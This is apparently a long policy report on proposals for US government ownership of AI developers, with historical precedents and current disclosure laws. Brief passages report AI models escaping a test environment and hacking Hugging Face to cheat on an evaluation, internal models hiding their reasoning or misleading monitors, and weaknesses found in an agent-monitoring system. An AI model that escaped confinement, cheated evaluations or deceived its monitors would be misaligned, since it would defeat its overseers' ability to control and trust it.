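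The commission would vote all its shares and appoint as many directors as those votes allowed. The directors it appointed would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a proposal but could not pass one if every other shareholder objected. Private shareholders rarely all vote the same way, so the commission would usually win.

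The commission would have to publish its votes at least every quarter and issue a yearly account of the main positions its directors took. The yearly account would leave out significant information that a company had not made public. Large buyers of AI products would have to report their purchases to the tax authorities, which would help officials identify the companies that owed the tax.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and says a 5% annual payout could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since the payout would total $350 billion. But the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Fast-growing technology companies pay small dividends or none, and Anthropic is still making a loss. Unless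 the commission made companies pay out far more, the first cheques would be much smaller than $1,000.

### Would the bill survive in court?

Opponents could argue that the bill takes property without compensation and merely calls it a tax. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without paying for it, even though the growers might later receive some of the proceeds. Shares in a company are also property. Supporters could reply that Congress has very wide powers to tax, that taxes are not normally takings, and that shareholders would keep all their shares. The last point is weak, because each share would be worth half as much. If the courts sided with the opponents, they would block the levy or make the government pay for the shares, which would defeat the levy's purpose.

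Another objection is that the levy may be a direct tax, a category that includes taxes on owning property. The Constitution requires direct taxes to fall on each state in proportion to its population. Dividing the tax this way would be unworkable for a few companies, most of them on the west coast. To avoid this rule, the bill describes its levy as an excise on AI activity. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1911, when it upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation. However, that tax was 1% of income, while the bill's levy depends on who owns the company and takes half of the company. In 2024 the Court upheld a tax on foreign companies' undistributed profits but said it was not ruling on taxes on wealth.

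The commission is also open to legal challenge. Requiring the president to choose members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders might interfere with his power of appointment, and since 2020 the Supreme Court has made it harder for Congress to protect officials from dismissal. These flaws matter less, because a court could strike out those clauses and leave the fund in place. But the president could then fill the commission with loyalists, though Sanders wanted it to be independent.

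The property objection seems the most serious, and Congress could reduce the risk by letting companies pay in cash instead of shares. Few could afford to, so most would still issue shares.

### Smaller stakes

In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had proposed a far more modest plan, in which the leading American developers would each give 5% of their shares to a public fund. The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Altman had discussed the idea with Trump, two cabinet members and Sanders. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* describes the talks as very preliminary.

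The administration's best-known stake is in the chipmaker Intel, where it paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company in August 2025. Most of that money came from converting grants that Congress had already approved under the CHIPS Act, which supports American chip production. There is no comparable funding for AI developers, and Axios reports that a deal with them would probably need an act of Congress.

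| Stake | What the government gives | Votes and board seats |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 9.9% (2025) | $8.9 billion, mostly in grants already promised | No board seat; the government votes with Intel's board on most matters |
| OpenAI's suggestion, 5% of each leading developer | Nothing, on the reported terms | Not specified in the reports |
| Trump's proposals for AI | Undecided; in June 2026 he said he was exploring options | Undecided |
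| Sanders's bill, 50% | Nothing | Full votes and as many directors as they allow |

Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July, giving the government a large paper profit on its stake. But the rise reflects a boom in chip shares and is little evidence of whether the government is a good owner. A 5% stake in a developer would bring little formal power, even with voting rights. Its main effect might be on the government's own behaviour, because officials who restricted a model's release would reduce the value of the public's shares. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares Kalash's doubts about a state that both owns and regulates a company.

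### What a takeover would cost

Anthropic's market value passed $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November, but later fell. OpenAI is not listed, and its $1.25 trillion valuation is a target for its current fundraising. Based on these round figures, the government would pay roughly the following amounts.

| Purchase | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 billion | $63 billion |
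| Just over half | $1 trillion | $625 billion |
| The whole company | $2 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| The whole company, at a 30% premium | $2.6 trillion | $1.63 trillion |

Buying both companies outright would cost $3.25 trillion before any premium, compared with federal tax revenue of a little over $5 trillion a year. If the government borrowed $2 trillion at 4% to buy Anthropic, it would pay $80 billion a year in interest, which is more than Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $68 billion.

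The real price could be quite different, because Anthropic has sold only a small part of itself on the stock market, and not all its owners may accept the price of those few shares. In a voluntary takeover, a buyer often pays 20% to 40% above the market price to persuade owners to sell. A forced purchase would probably avoid most of this premium, because the owners could not refuse, but they would argue in court for years over what the company had been worth. The government also could not count on lowering the price by restricting a developer's sales before buying it, since courts generally ignore a fall in value that the takeover itself has caused.

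Owning half of a developer's shares might not give the government control. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, a non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors, and Anthropic gave a trust similar power over most of its board before going public. The government would also need to change these arrangements. Sanders's bill tries to deal with this by giving the Treasury half of every class of shares.

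On top of the purchase price, the government would take on the company's computing commitments. It might also lose researchers. Much of their pay comes as shares that they receive only if they stay, and a full purchase would turn those shares into cash or cancel them. The government would then need a new and expensive way to keep people, and it would owe the owners the company's value on the day of the takeover even if the best researchers soon left.

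## What happened when governments nationalised or contracted out strategic industries?

Governments have chosen between ownership and contracting before, for jet engines, nuclear warheads and airport security. None of these cases isolates the effect of ownership, because governments changed other things at the same time. But they left accounts and audits to study, whereas no government has taken over an AI developer.

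### Rolls-Royce and Lockheed

In the late 1960s, Rolls-Royce agreed to develop a new jet engine, the RB211, for Lockheed's TriStar airliner at a fixed price and by a fixed date. The company expected the launch to cost £65 million, of which the British government would pay £47 million. By autumn 1970 the estimate had risen to £135 million. In January 1971 Rolls-Royce found that it would lose £110,000 on every engine and owe heavy penalties for late delivery. Cancelling the project would have cost more than the company was worth. On 4 February the board called in a receiver to take charge of the company's assets for its creditors.

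Lord Carrington, the defence secretary, told the House of Lords that doing nothing was unthinkable because almost the whole Royal Air Force depended on Rolls-Royce, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *Rolls-Royce (Purchase) Bill*). But taking over the entire company would have meant inheriting its RB211 contract with Lockheed and that contract's unlimited losses. So the government bought only the engine businesses that it and other customers needed, at a price to be negotiated with the receiver. A week after the collapse, the receiver disowned the Lockheed contract. Rolls-Royce later agreed a new one at a higher price.

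Disputes over military contracts had already cost Lockheed $484 million when the collapse of Rolls-Royce ended Lockheed's talks with banks about a $600 million loan. The British government would not promise the Rolls-Royce engine unless it knew that Lockheed would build the aircraft. Congress therefore agreed in August 1971 to guarantee up to $250 million of bank loans to Lockheed. The bill passed the House by 192 votes to 189, according to Time's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle*. Supporters argued that a bankruptcy could cost 60,000 jobs, disrupt military supplies and leave only two American makers of large airliners.

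| | Rolls-Royce | Lockheed |
|---|---|---|
| Form of rescue | State purchase of the engine businesses | State guarantee of bank loans |
| Public money | £508 million in share capital, plus loans and development aid | No payout; up to $245 million at risk |
| Duration | 16 years | 6 years |
| Formal control | Sole shareholder, with a board told to act commercially | A three-member federal board that could block asset sales and change the management |
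| Direct financial result | No dividends; sale for £1.36 billion in 1987 | Net earnings of $30.5 million |

The British government put £508 million into Rolls-Royce shares, equivalent to £1.06 billion in 1986 prices, according to ministers' answers in Hansard (1987). The sale raised £1.36 billion (Hansard, 1990), but £283 million went into the company as new capital, leaving about £1.08 billion. Taxpayers therefore roughly recovered their share capital after inflation, but earned nothing on it in the meantime. The company also repaid its government loans, except for £10 million that became shares (yearly figures in Hansard, 1986).

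The result looks worse when development aid is included. The government spent about £520 million on engines other than the original RB211 and had received £121 million in sales levies by the end of 1986, though it expected more. John Smith, for the Labour opposition, said the original RB211 had cost the state another £203 million after receipts, according to Hansard's *Rolls-Royce*. From 1973 the government had also promised to meet the company's debts if it failed, so lenders were protected for 14 years.

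The American government made a small profit on Lockheed. It collected $26.5 million in fees and $4.9 million in interest and spent less than $1 million on administration, according to *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (Staats, 1978). As with the 2008 rescues, this leaves out the risk that taxpayers took. Lockheed survived as an arms maker, but it sold only 250 TriStars and left the airliner business in the 1980s. Rolls-Royce developed the RB211 into a family of engines that still powers large airliners. Ownership alone does not explain the difference, since Rolls-Royce could sell its engine to Boeing while Lockheed had to find buyers for a whole aircraft.

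The government intended to stay out of Rolls-Royce's daily business. In a memorandum printed in Hansard (1974), it told the board to behave as far as possible like that of a private company. The board needed the government's consent to enter new fields or sell important parts of the company, and had to consult it before choosing a chairman. The government acknowledged in the memorandum that it would be shareholder, banker and main customer at once. Ministers did not publish the memorandum until June 1974. By then a new government had ordered Rolls-Royce to cancel its contracts to service aircraft engines in Chile, where the armed forces had seized power, and had refused to compensate the company. The government might have stopped a private company too, through export controls, but ownership made this easier.

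Lockheed's guarantee came with more formal checks. The federal board could inspect the company's books, and Lockheed could not pay dividends on its ordinary shares. *Guidelines For Rescuing Large Failing Firms And Municipalities* (1984), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, recommends that a government approve a rescued company's main plans but not write them, because writing them might make it responsible for the outcome. The GAO did not judge whether the Lockheed programme had succeeded. In 1972 it had fought the guarantee board over whether it could review the board's decisions, according to a GAO letter from that year.

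As with a frontier AI model, nobody could know beforehand what the RB211 would cost or how well it would work. The rescue of Rolls-Royce also shows how a government could save an AI developer's useful parts without taking on all its computing contracts. But airlines keep jet engines for decades and buy spare parts for them, so Rolls-Royce could expect steady income later, whereas AI models go out of date within months. Rolls-Royce's engineers also had fewer alternative employers than AI researchers do.

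The Rolls-Royce case gives some reason to doubt Gary Marcus's prediction that foreigners would shun a developer partly owned by the American state. In 1987, after 16 years of state ownership, 270 airlines and more than 110 armed forces used Rolls-Royce engines. However, AI customers may send a developer confidential documents, which airlines do not send their engine maker, and they can switch chatbots more easily than an airline can replace its engines.

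### The Atomic Weapons Establishment

Britain makes and maintains its nuclear warheads at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). The state has always owned the sites, but in 1993 it hired a private consortium to run them, and in 1999 it gave a different one a 25-year contract. By 2020 Lockheed Martin held 51% of the operating consortium, and Jacobs and Serco held the rest, according to *No Go for GOCO*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI. The Ministry of Defence took over the operating company on 1 July 2021 and made it a public body at arm's length from ministers, as it confirmed to Parliament (Ministry of Defence, 2021).

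The Ministry of Defence's *Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) Written Ministerial Statement* (2020) gives the official reasons. The ministry wanted a simpler relationship with AWE, more agility in managing the nuclear deterrent, and more freedom to invest in staff, technology and infrastructure. It did not accuse the contractors of breaking their contract. In a letter to Parliament's spending committee, Lovegrove (2020), the ministry's top civil servant, credited the old arrangement with bringing stability but wanted more direct control over the programme's risks, which the contract had been meant to pass to industry.

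The record under the contractors was poor. Three British nuclear construction projects ran £1.35 billion over budget and between 1.7 and 6.3 years late, according to *Management of nuclear licensed infrastructure projects*, a 2020 report from the National Audit Office, which audits public spending. The largest project, a plant at AWE called Mensa for assembling and dismantling warheads, went over by £1.07 billion, or 146% of its original budget. AWE was also fined £1 million in 2018 over an electrical accident.

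Yet better contractors would not have prevented most of the overspending. Janes attributes £647 million of the extra cost across the three projects, nearly half the total, to starting work before the requirements and designs were settled, and only £87 million to contractors missing deadlines or quality standards. The auditors blamed the ministry for managing its requirements badly, and had earlier found that it was losing its own nuclear expertise and borrowing specialists from AWE. A customer short of its own experts will struggle to judge its contractor's work.

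Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, similarly argue that American agencies have weakened their own capacity by contracting out so much technical work. They want the government to hire AI specialists who could build public systems and judge private ones. Such specialists would be useful whether the government nationalises or contracts, since a ministry that cannot specify a warhead plant for a contractor will probably not specify it well for its own staff.

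Public ownership has not yet produced clean accounts at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). The National Audit Office's *Spending watchdog issues qualified opinions on Ministry of Defence accounts* reports that the auditor qualified his opinion on the ministry's 2024–25 accounts because the ministry had not provided adequate records for £6.13 billion of unfinished AWE projects. About £1.5 billion of this related to older projects whose recorded value had not changed for several years. The ministry and AWE began a review and planned to reflect the results in the following year's accounts. Inadequate records do not prove that anyone wasted the money, and some of the problem may date from when contractors ran AWE. The audit also does not show whether AWE now builds faster or more cheaply.

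The takeover moved other costs to the state. In 2022 the ministry guaranteed one of AWE's pension schemes, as Quin (2022) told Parliament. AWE also became subject to British freedom-of-information law and now publishes its own annual report, though the report for the year to March 2025 did not appear until January 2026 (AWE, 2026).

For AI, the most useful part of this case may be how easily the government ended the contract. It already owned the land and buildings, so it gave notice and took charge eight months later. By contrast, it considered buying back a privately owned naval dockyard at Devonport and found it too expensive. The ministry also generally keeps the intellectual property from nuclear work, whereas in other fields it usually leaves it with contractors. An American government that wanted the option of running a secure AI site itself would do well to own the building and the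 model weights from the start.

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) is much more like a site for AI models too dangerous to sell than like OpenAI. It has one main customer, and its warheads stay in service for decades. If mismanagement delayed a building there by six years, the ministry would still need it, but the same delay to a data centre would leave its chips obsolete before it opened.

### Airport screening

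Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US airlines hired private companies to screen passengers. Congress then created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to build a federal workforce, but let five airports keep private screeners for a trial. Since 2004, any airport has been able to apply to use private screeners. The TSA pays for screening at both kinds of airport, approves the private companies and sets the rules. As of August 2026, 20 airports used private screeners, including San Francisco and Kansas City.

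At US airports, public and private screeners do the same job at the same time, which allows a comparison that isn't possible for Rolls-Royce or AWE. In 2008 the TSA published a comparison of the 2007 bills from six airports with private screeners against its estimate of what federal staff would have cost there. Private screening cost 17.4% more, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009). Consultants working for the TSA used a different method and found that it had cost 9% to 17% more.

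The TSA also compared performance on five measures, including waiting times and how well screeners spotted images of weapons that software had inserted into their X-rays. It rated the airports with private screeners as average, but it defined average as roughly the middle 68% of airports of the same type, so an airport could do worse than four-fifths of them and still qualify. The consultants rated private screeners as equal to federal ones or better.

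The GAO found serious gaps in the TSA's study, which had left out some costs of federal staff, such as accident compensation, liability insurance and part of their pensions, as well as the corporate tax that private contractors pay. When the TSA included these and corrected for overlapping managers, its estimate of the contractors' extra cost fell to 3% for 2011, according to the GAO's *Aviation Security* (2011). Most of the original cost difference therefore seems to have come from the accounting. The GAO still wanted better evidence that the data were reliable, and the TSA had not tested whether differences in performance were due to chance or to the size and layout of the airports.

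A House committee reached the opposite conclusion on cost in 2011. It compared federal airport screening in Los Angeles with private screening in San Francisco and found the private model cheaper and more efficient, according to HSToday's *House Committee Report Disputes TSA Findings On Private Airport Screening* (2011). A comparison of two airports cannot separate the effect of private staff from other differences between the airports.

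Later evidence did not settle whether private airport screeners performed better or cost less than federal ones. In 2012 the GAO found that the TSA did not track private screeners' performance separately over time. In 2015 it found that the TSA's cost estimates were still unreliable, and that the agency had not sent Congress the yearly comparisons it prepared. By then the TSA also rejected any bid above its own estimate of what federal screening would cost, according to GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2015). Because this rule capped the initial prices of private contracts, those prices are little evidence of which model is inherently cheaper.

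Federal and private airport screeners differed most clearly when funding from Congress lapsed. The TSA's acting head told a House panel that, by April 2026, federal screeners had missed nearly $1 billion in wages during that financial year's funding disputes, while private screeners had not missed a payday (The Spokesman-Review, *TSA looks to privatize amid continued funding lapse woes*). Some federal screeners stopped coming to work, and queues grew. The same vulnerability to funding lapses would be a serious weakness in a government AI agency, because researchers might leave and the agency could not always pause training a model until Congress passed a budget.

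The Trump administration proposed giving airport screening contractors a larger role, including control of the screening equipment. The screeners' union objected that this would reduce accountability and transparency (NPR, *TSA's new 'Gold+' program looks to increase private security screening at airports*, 2026) and later sued for records about the proposal. The TSA dropped the plan on 24 August without giving a specific reason (Afar, *TSA's Plan to Privatize Security Was Quietly Canceled*).

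The small measured differences between public and private airport screening are weak evidence that ownership would matter little in AI. The TSA pointed out that its rules leave private companies almost no freedom over staffing, pay or methods. The agency can also train a new screener in four to six months and, unlike an AI developer, does not have to win foreign customers or invent a better product every year. The comparison might apply to routine AI work, such as running a fixed set of safety tests, but hardly to research.

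### The American nuclear laboratories

TBPN's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) points out that the Manhattan Project, the usual precedent for a state AI project, did not nationalise an existing company. The government created a new industry, owned the sites and hired others to run most of them. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the atomic bombs. DuPont built and operated the Hanford plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The project cost around $2 billion and tested a bomb in July 1945, about three years after the army took charge.

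Congress handed the sites to a civilian agency after the war but kept the contractor system. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos. The University of California ran both, yet they developed rival designs, so state ownership does not have to mean a single project. The laboratories helped to build the hydrogen bomb, and since 1992 they have maintained American warheads without test explosions, using some of the world's fastest supercomputers. They have kept up in a demanding field for decades, even though the government was their main customer and no private rival could legally sell the same product.

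Officials hid the Manhattan Project from Congress more successfully than from Soviet spies. Most members did not know what they were funding. Harry Truman, who investigated military waste as a senator, agreed not to look into the project and learned the details only after he became president. State ownership and armed guards did not stop Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists who already had access at Los Alamos, from passing secrets to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb in 1949 closely followed an American design.

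Secrecy also hid harm to the public. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors connected with the project injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, mostly without their informed consent, and the full story came out only in the 1990s. Hanford released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air in the 1940s, but its neighbours did not learn how much until the government published documents in 1986. The clean-up there will probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars. At Los Alamos, two scientists died after accidents with the same plutonium core in 1945 and 1946. Owning the sites did not make the government disclose the dangers, but ownership alone does not explain these events, because many of them happened in the rush of wartime or soon afterwards and private companies ran some of the sites.

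The contracts do give officials some power to penalise poor performance. In 2014 a drum of waste, badly packed at Los Alamos, burst in an underground store in New Mexico, which then stayed closed for almost three years. The government withheld about 90% of the contractor's fee for the year and later held a new competition for the contract. The University of California belonged to both the losing and the winning consortium, so changing the contract did not end the government's reliance on people who already knew how to run the laboratory.

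A developer's researchers would be even harder to keep. In 1943 a physicist who wanted to work on the bomb had to join the project, and many did because they feared that Germany would build one first. AI researchers could leave for other employers unless the government took over or closed them all. Stolen secrets can also be used sooner in AI. Even with stolen secrets, the Soviet Union needed reactors and years of work to produce plutonium, while a thief with model weights needs only enough chips to run them.

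In 1954 Congress separated civilian nuclear power from weapons by letting private companies build and run reactors under licence while the government kept control of the bombs. A power station cannot explode like a nuclear bomb, but a single AI model can serve both ordinary and dangerous uses. This would make it harder to put a few dangerous AI systems in state hands and leave the rest of the industry private.

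## What must private AI developers disclose today?

The secrecy of the nuclear laboratories is an argument against state ownership of AI only if private developers are more open. These developers must give some information to investors, state governments and the European Union, and they publish more by choice. Much of the rest comes out through lawsuits, resignations and leaks.

### Reports to investors

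Anthropic took on the full duties of a listed company when its shares began trading in November 2026. It has to publish quarterly accounts and a longer annual report that describes its main risks. It also has to report some events within four business days, including any cyberattack it judges material. Investors can sue over false statements, and deliberate fraud is a crime. The markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can also seek fines.

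Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. This test sometimes helps the public by accident, as when Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model. But it can miss dangers that would harm other people and cost the company nothing.

These rules also apply unevenly to developers. OpenAI has delayed its share sale, so it does not file such reports yet. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, files them but is so large that it can reveal very little about DeepMind.

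### California, New York and Europe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets the state's rules, which are mainly about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as the model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised or escaping control.

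Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders were involved in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessments of models they use internally.

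New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to California's frontier AI law. The original version required a yearly independent audit and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments signed in March 2026 removed both provisions, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments also require developers to disclose certain owners and let the state's financial regulator write further reporting rules. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

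The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Developers must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documents ready for regulators. They must also assess the most capable models for serious risks and reduce those risks.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
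| Computing used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

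California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to matter much to Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged more than $1 million every eight minutes. At Anthropic's current rate of revenue, the maximum European fine would be about $2 billion.

The American laws also define a reportable incident narrowly. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone is hurt, the harm is catastrophic, or the model deceived the developer in a way that greatly increased the danger. In 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. California decided that this did not meet its reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53,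 thinks the governor should not have vetoed his broader earlier bill.

A similar loophole applies to the theft of model weights. A developer need not tell California about a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, even though the theft might have armed a foreign state. A listed company would probably have to tell its investors. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to report such thefts within five days.

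The public may learn little about the incidents developers report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from California's public-records law. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without names. Developers can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though they must explain why and keep the full version for five years. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, but conclude that California needs more information on serious incidents and better independent assessment.

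### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws by passing its own (pre-emption), but President Trump cannot do this by himself. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to pre-empt the state laws. These laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act, according to Cooley.

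Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October. On 18 November, California recommended further legislation to close what it called a federal oversight gap (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). So far, the main effect of the campaign to pre-empt state AI laws may be uncertainty about how long those laws will last.

### What developers publish by choice

Developers published safety frameworks and system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and test results, before any state required them. SB 53 made a basic version compulsory but left most of the detail to the developer, so a company can comply with a short summary or publish hundreds of pages.

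Outside testing is also mostly voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that this testing is not independent enough, because developers control the access and much of the computing power that testers need. Groups without a relationship with a developer often cannot get full access to its models.

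METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has some of the best access to developers. According to its *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers let it use their models for free. It has been willing to criticise them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a researcher from another group had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents after spending three weeks attacking it.

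In its most important assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August and October 2026, its staff studied test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI had caused most of the acceleration.

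Outsiders could not have detected the acceleration from the models Anthropic had released. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that those models were consistent with a steady pace, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. The acceleration became clear only once METR included newer internal models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

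METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The report covered events only up to 15 July, so it was out of date almost immediately. A trust that helps govern Anthropic could have asked for an outside review of it but had not, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

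Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

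Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks. The second reason is serious, but because both reasons favour secrecy, outsiders cannot tell how much of the redaction was for safety and how much for profit. Neither reason would justify withholding the evidence from a regulator that could keep it confidential.

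### The models inside the companies

On 24 November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of the models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that staff had found the systems difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some employees wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problem was fixable.

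Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Axios relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot easily judge how common these views are or how serious the test results were.

Disclosure laws are weakest for models that developers have not released. California's SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. Until then, the state may receive a confidential summary of the risks. If a model deceives its developer, that can count as a reportable incident, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

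### Proposals in Congress

Several federal proposals would strengthen disclosure requirements but limit states' power to regulate AI. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft published in June 2026, would require large developers to report serious incidents to the government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also require independent safety audits and protect whistleblowers. In return, it would stop states from regulating model development for three years, as Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* explains. Critics object that this would prevent states from passing stronger rules.

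In September, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their products. The plan would also have blocked states from enforcing some of their own laws. Trump said existing powers were enough, which suggested he would not sign it, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

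Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would make developers test their most powerful models, publish their findings and submit to independent evaluation. It would also override certain state laws, including some of California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

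Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that developers might pay the evaluators, which would give the evaluators a conflict of interest. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but a regulator can inspect and punish those auditors. The bill's disclosure rules would need similar oversight of evaluators.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October that developers be required to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would address the main gap that METR's assessment exposed. McCandlish's objection to publishing the causes of the speed-up would still apply to public disclosure, but much less to a confidential report. Measurement is also difficult, since METR remained very unsure even with its exceptional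 access.

CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reported that the same group had urged the government in May to deny contracts to developers that failed a security review. That penalty would be weak against a company that can afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but the group also wanted Congress to create a permanent enforcement office.

Two other House bills are narrower. One, backed by Representative Ted Lieu, would require developers to report failures to the government and prepare responses, from a slowdown to a complete shutdown, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). The other would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, set rules on disclosing training data, testing and computing power, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take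 on 'black box' AI foundation models*. This second bill focuses on what users need to know before a commercial release, so it would probably reveal little about models that a company does not release.

### Which duties would survive state ownership?

If the government bought a minority stake in Anthropic, the company would still have to report to investors, as Intel does. If the government bought all the shares, those reports would normally end unless Congress required them. Congress requires them from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which has no private shareholders but sells bonds to the public and files annual and quarterly reports with the SEC. If the company became a government agency, it would publish budgets instead, and anyone could request its records under the Freedom of Information Act.

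State law would still apply to a company in which the government merely held shares. General Motors had to obey state law while the government owned most of it. But states cannot regulate a federal agency without Congress's consent, so SB 53 would probably not bind an agency that trained its own models.

It is less clear how far state law applies to a private contractor at a government-owned site. States can usually apply general laws to federal contractors but cannot single them out. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation, because it applied only to people working for the federal government there.

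Contracting can weaken SB 53 too. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. If a Pentagon contract prohibited a developer from disclosing its risk assessment of a classified model, the contract would probably prevail. The EU's AI Act would still cover a state-owned developer that sold models in Europe, but it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

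### Suing a state-owned developer

A family that sues a private developer over a death can demand the company's internal messages and question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. Courts often keep the documents confidential and many cases settle, but some of the evidence usually becomes public if a case goes to trial.

Suing the government is harder because of sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows claims for negligence by federal employees. Judges decide these claims without a jury, and the government does not pay punitive damages. The act also excludes claims based on officials' policy judgements, even poor ones.

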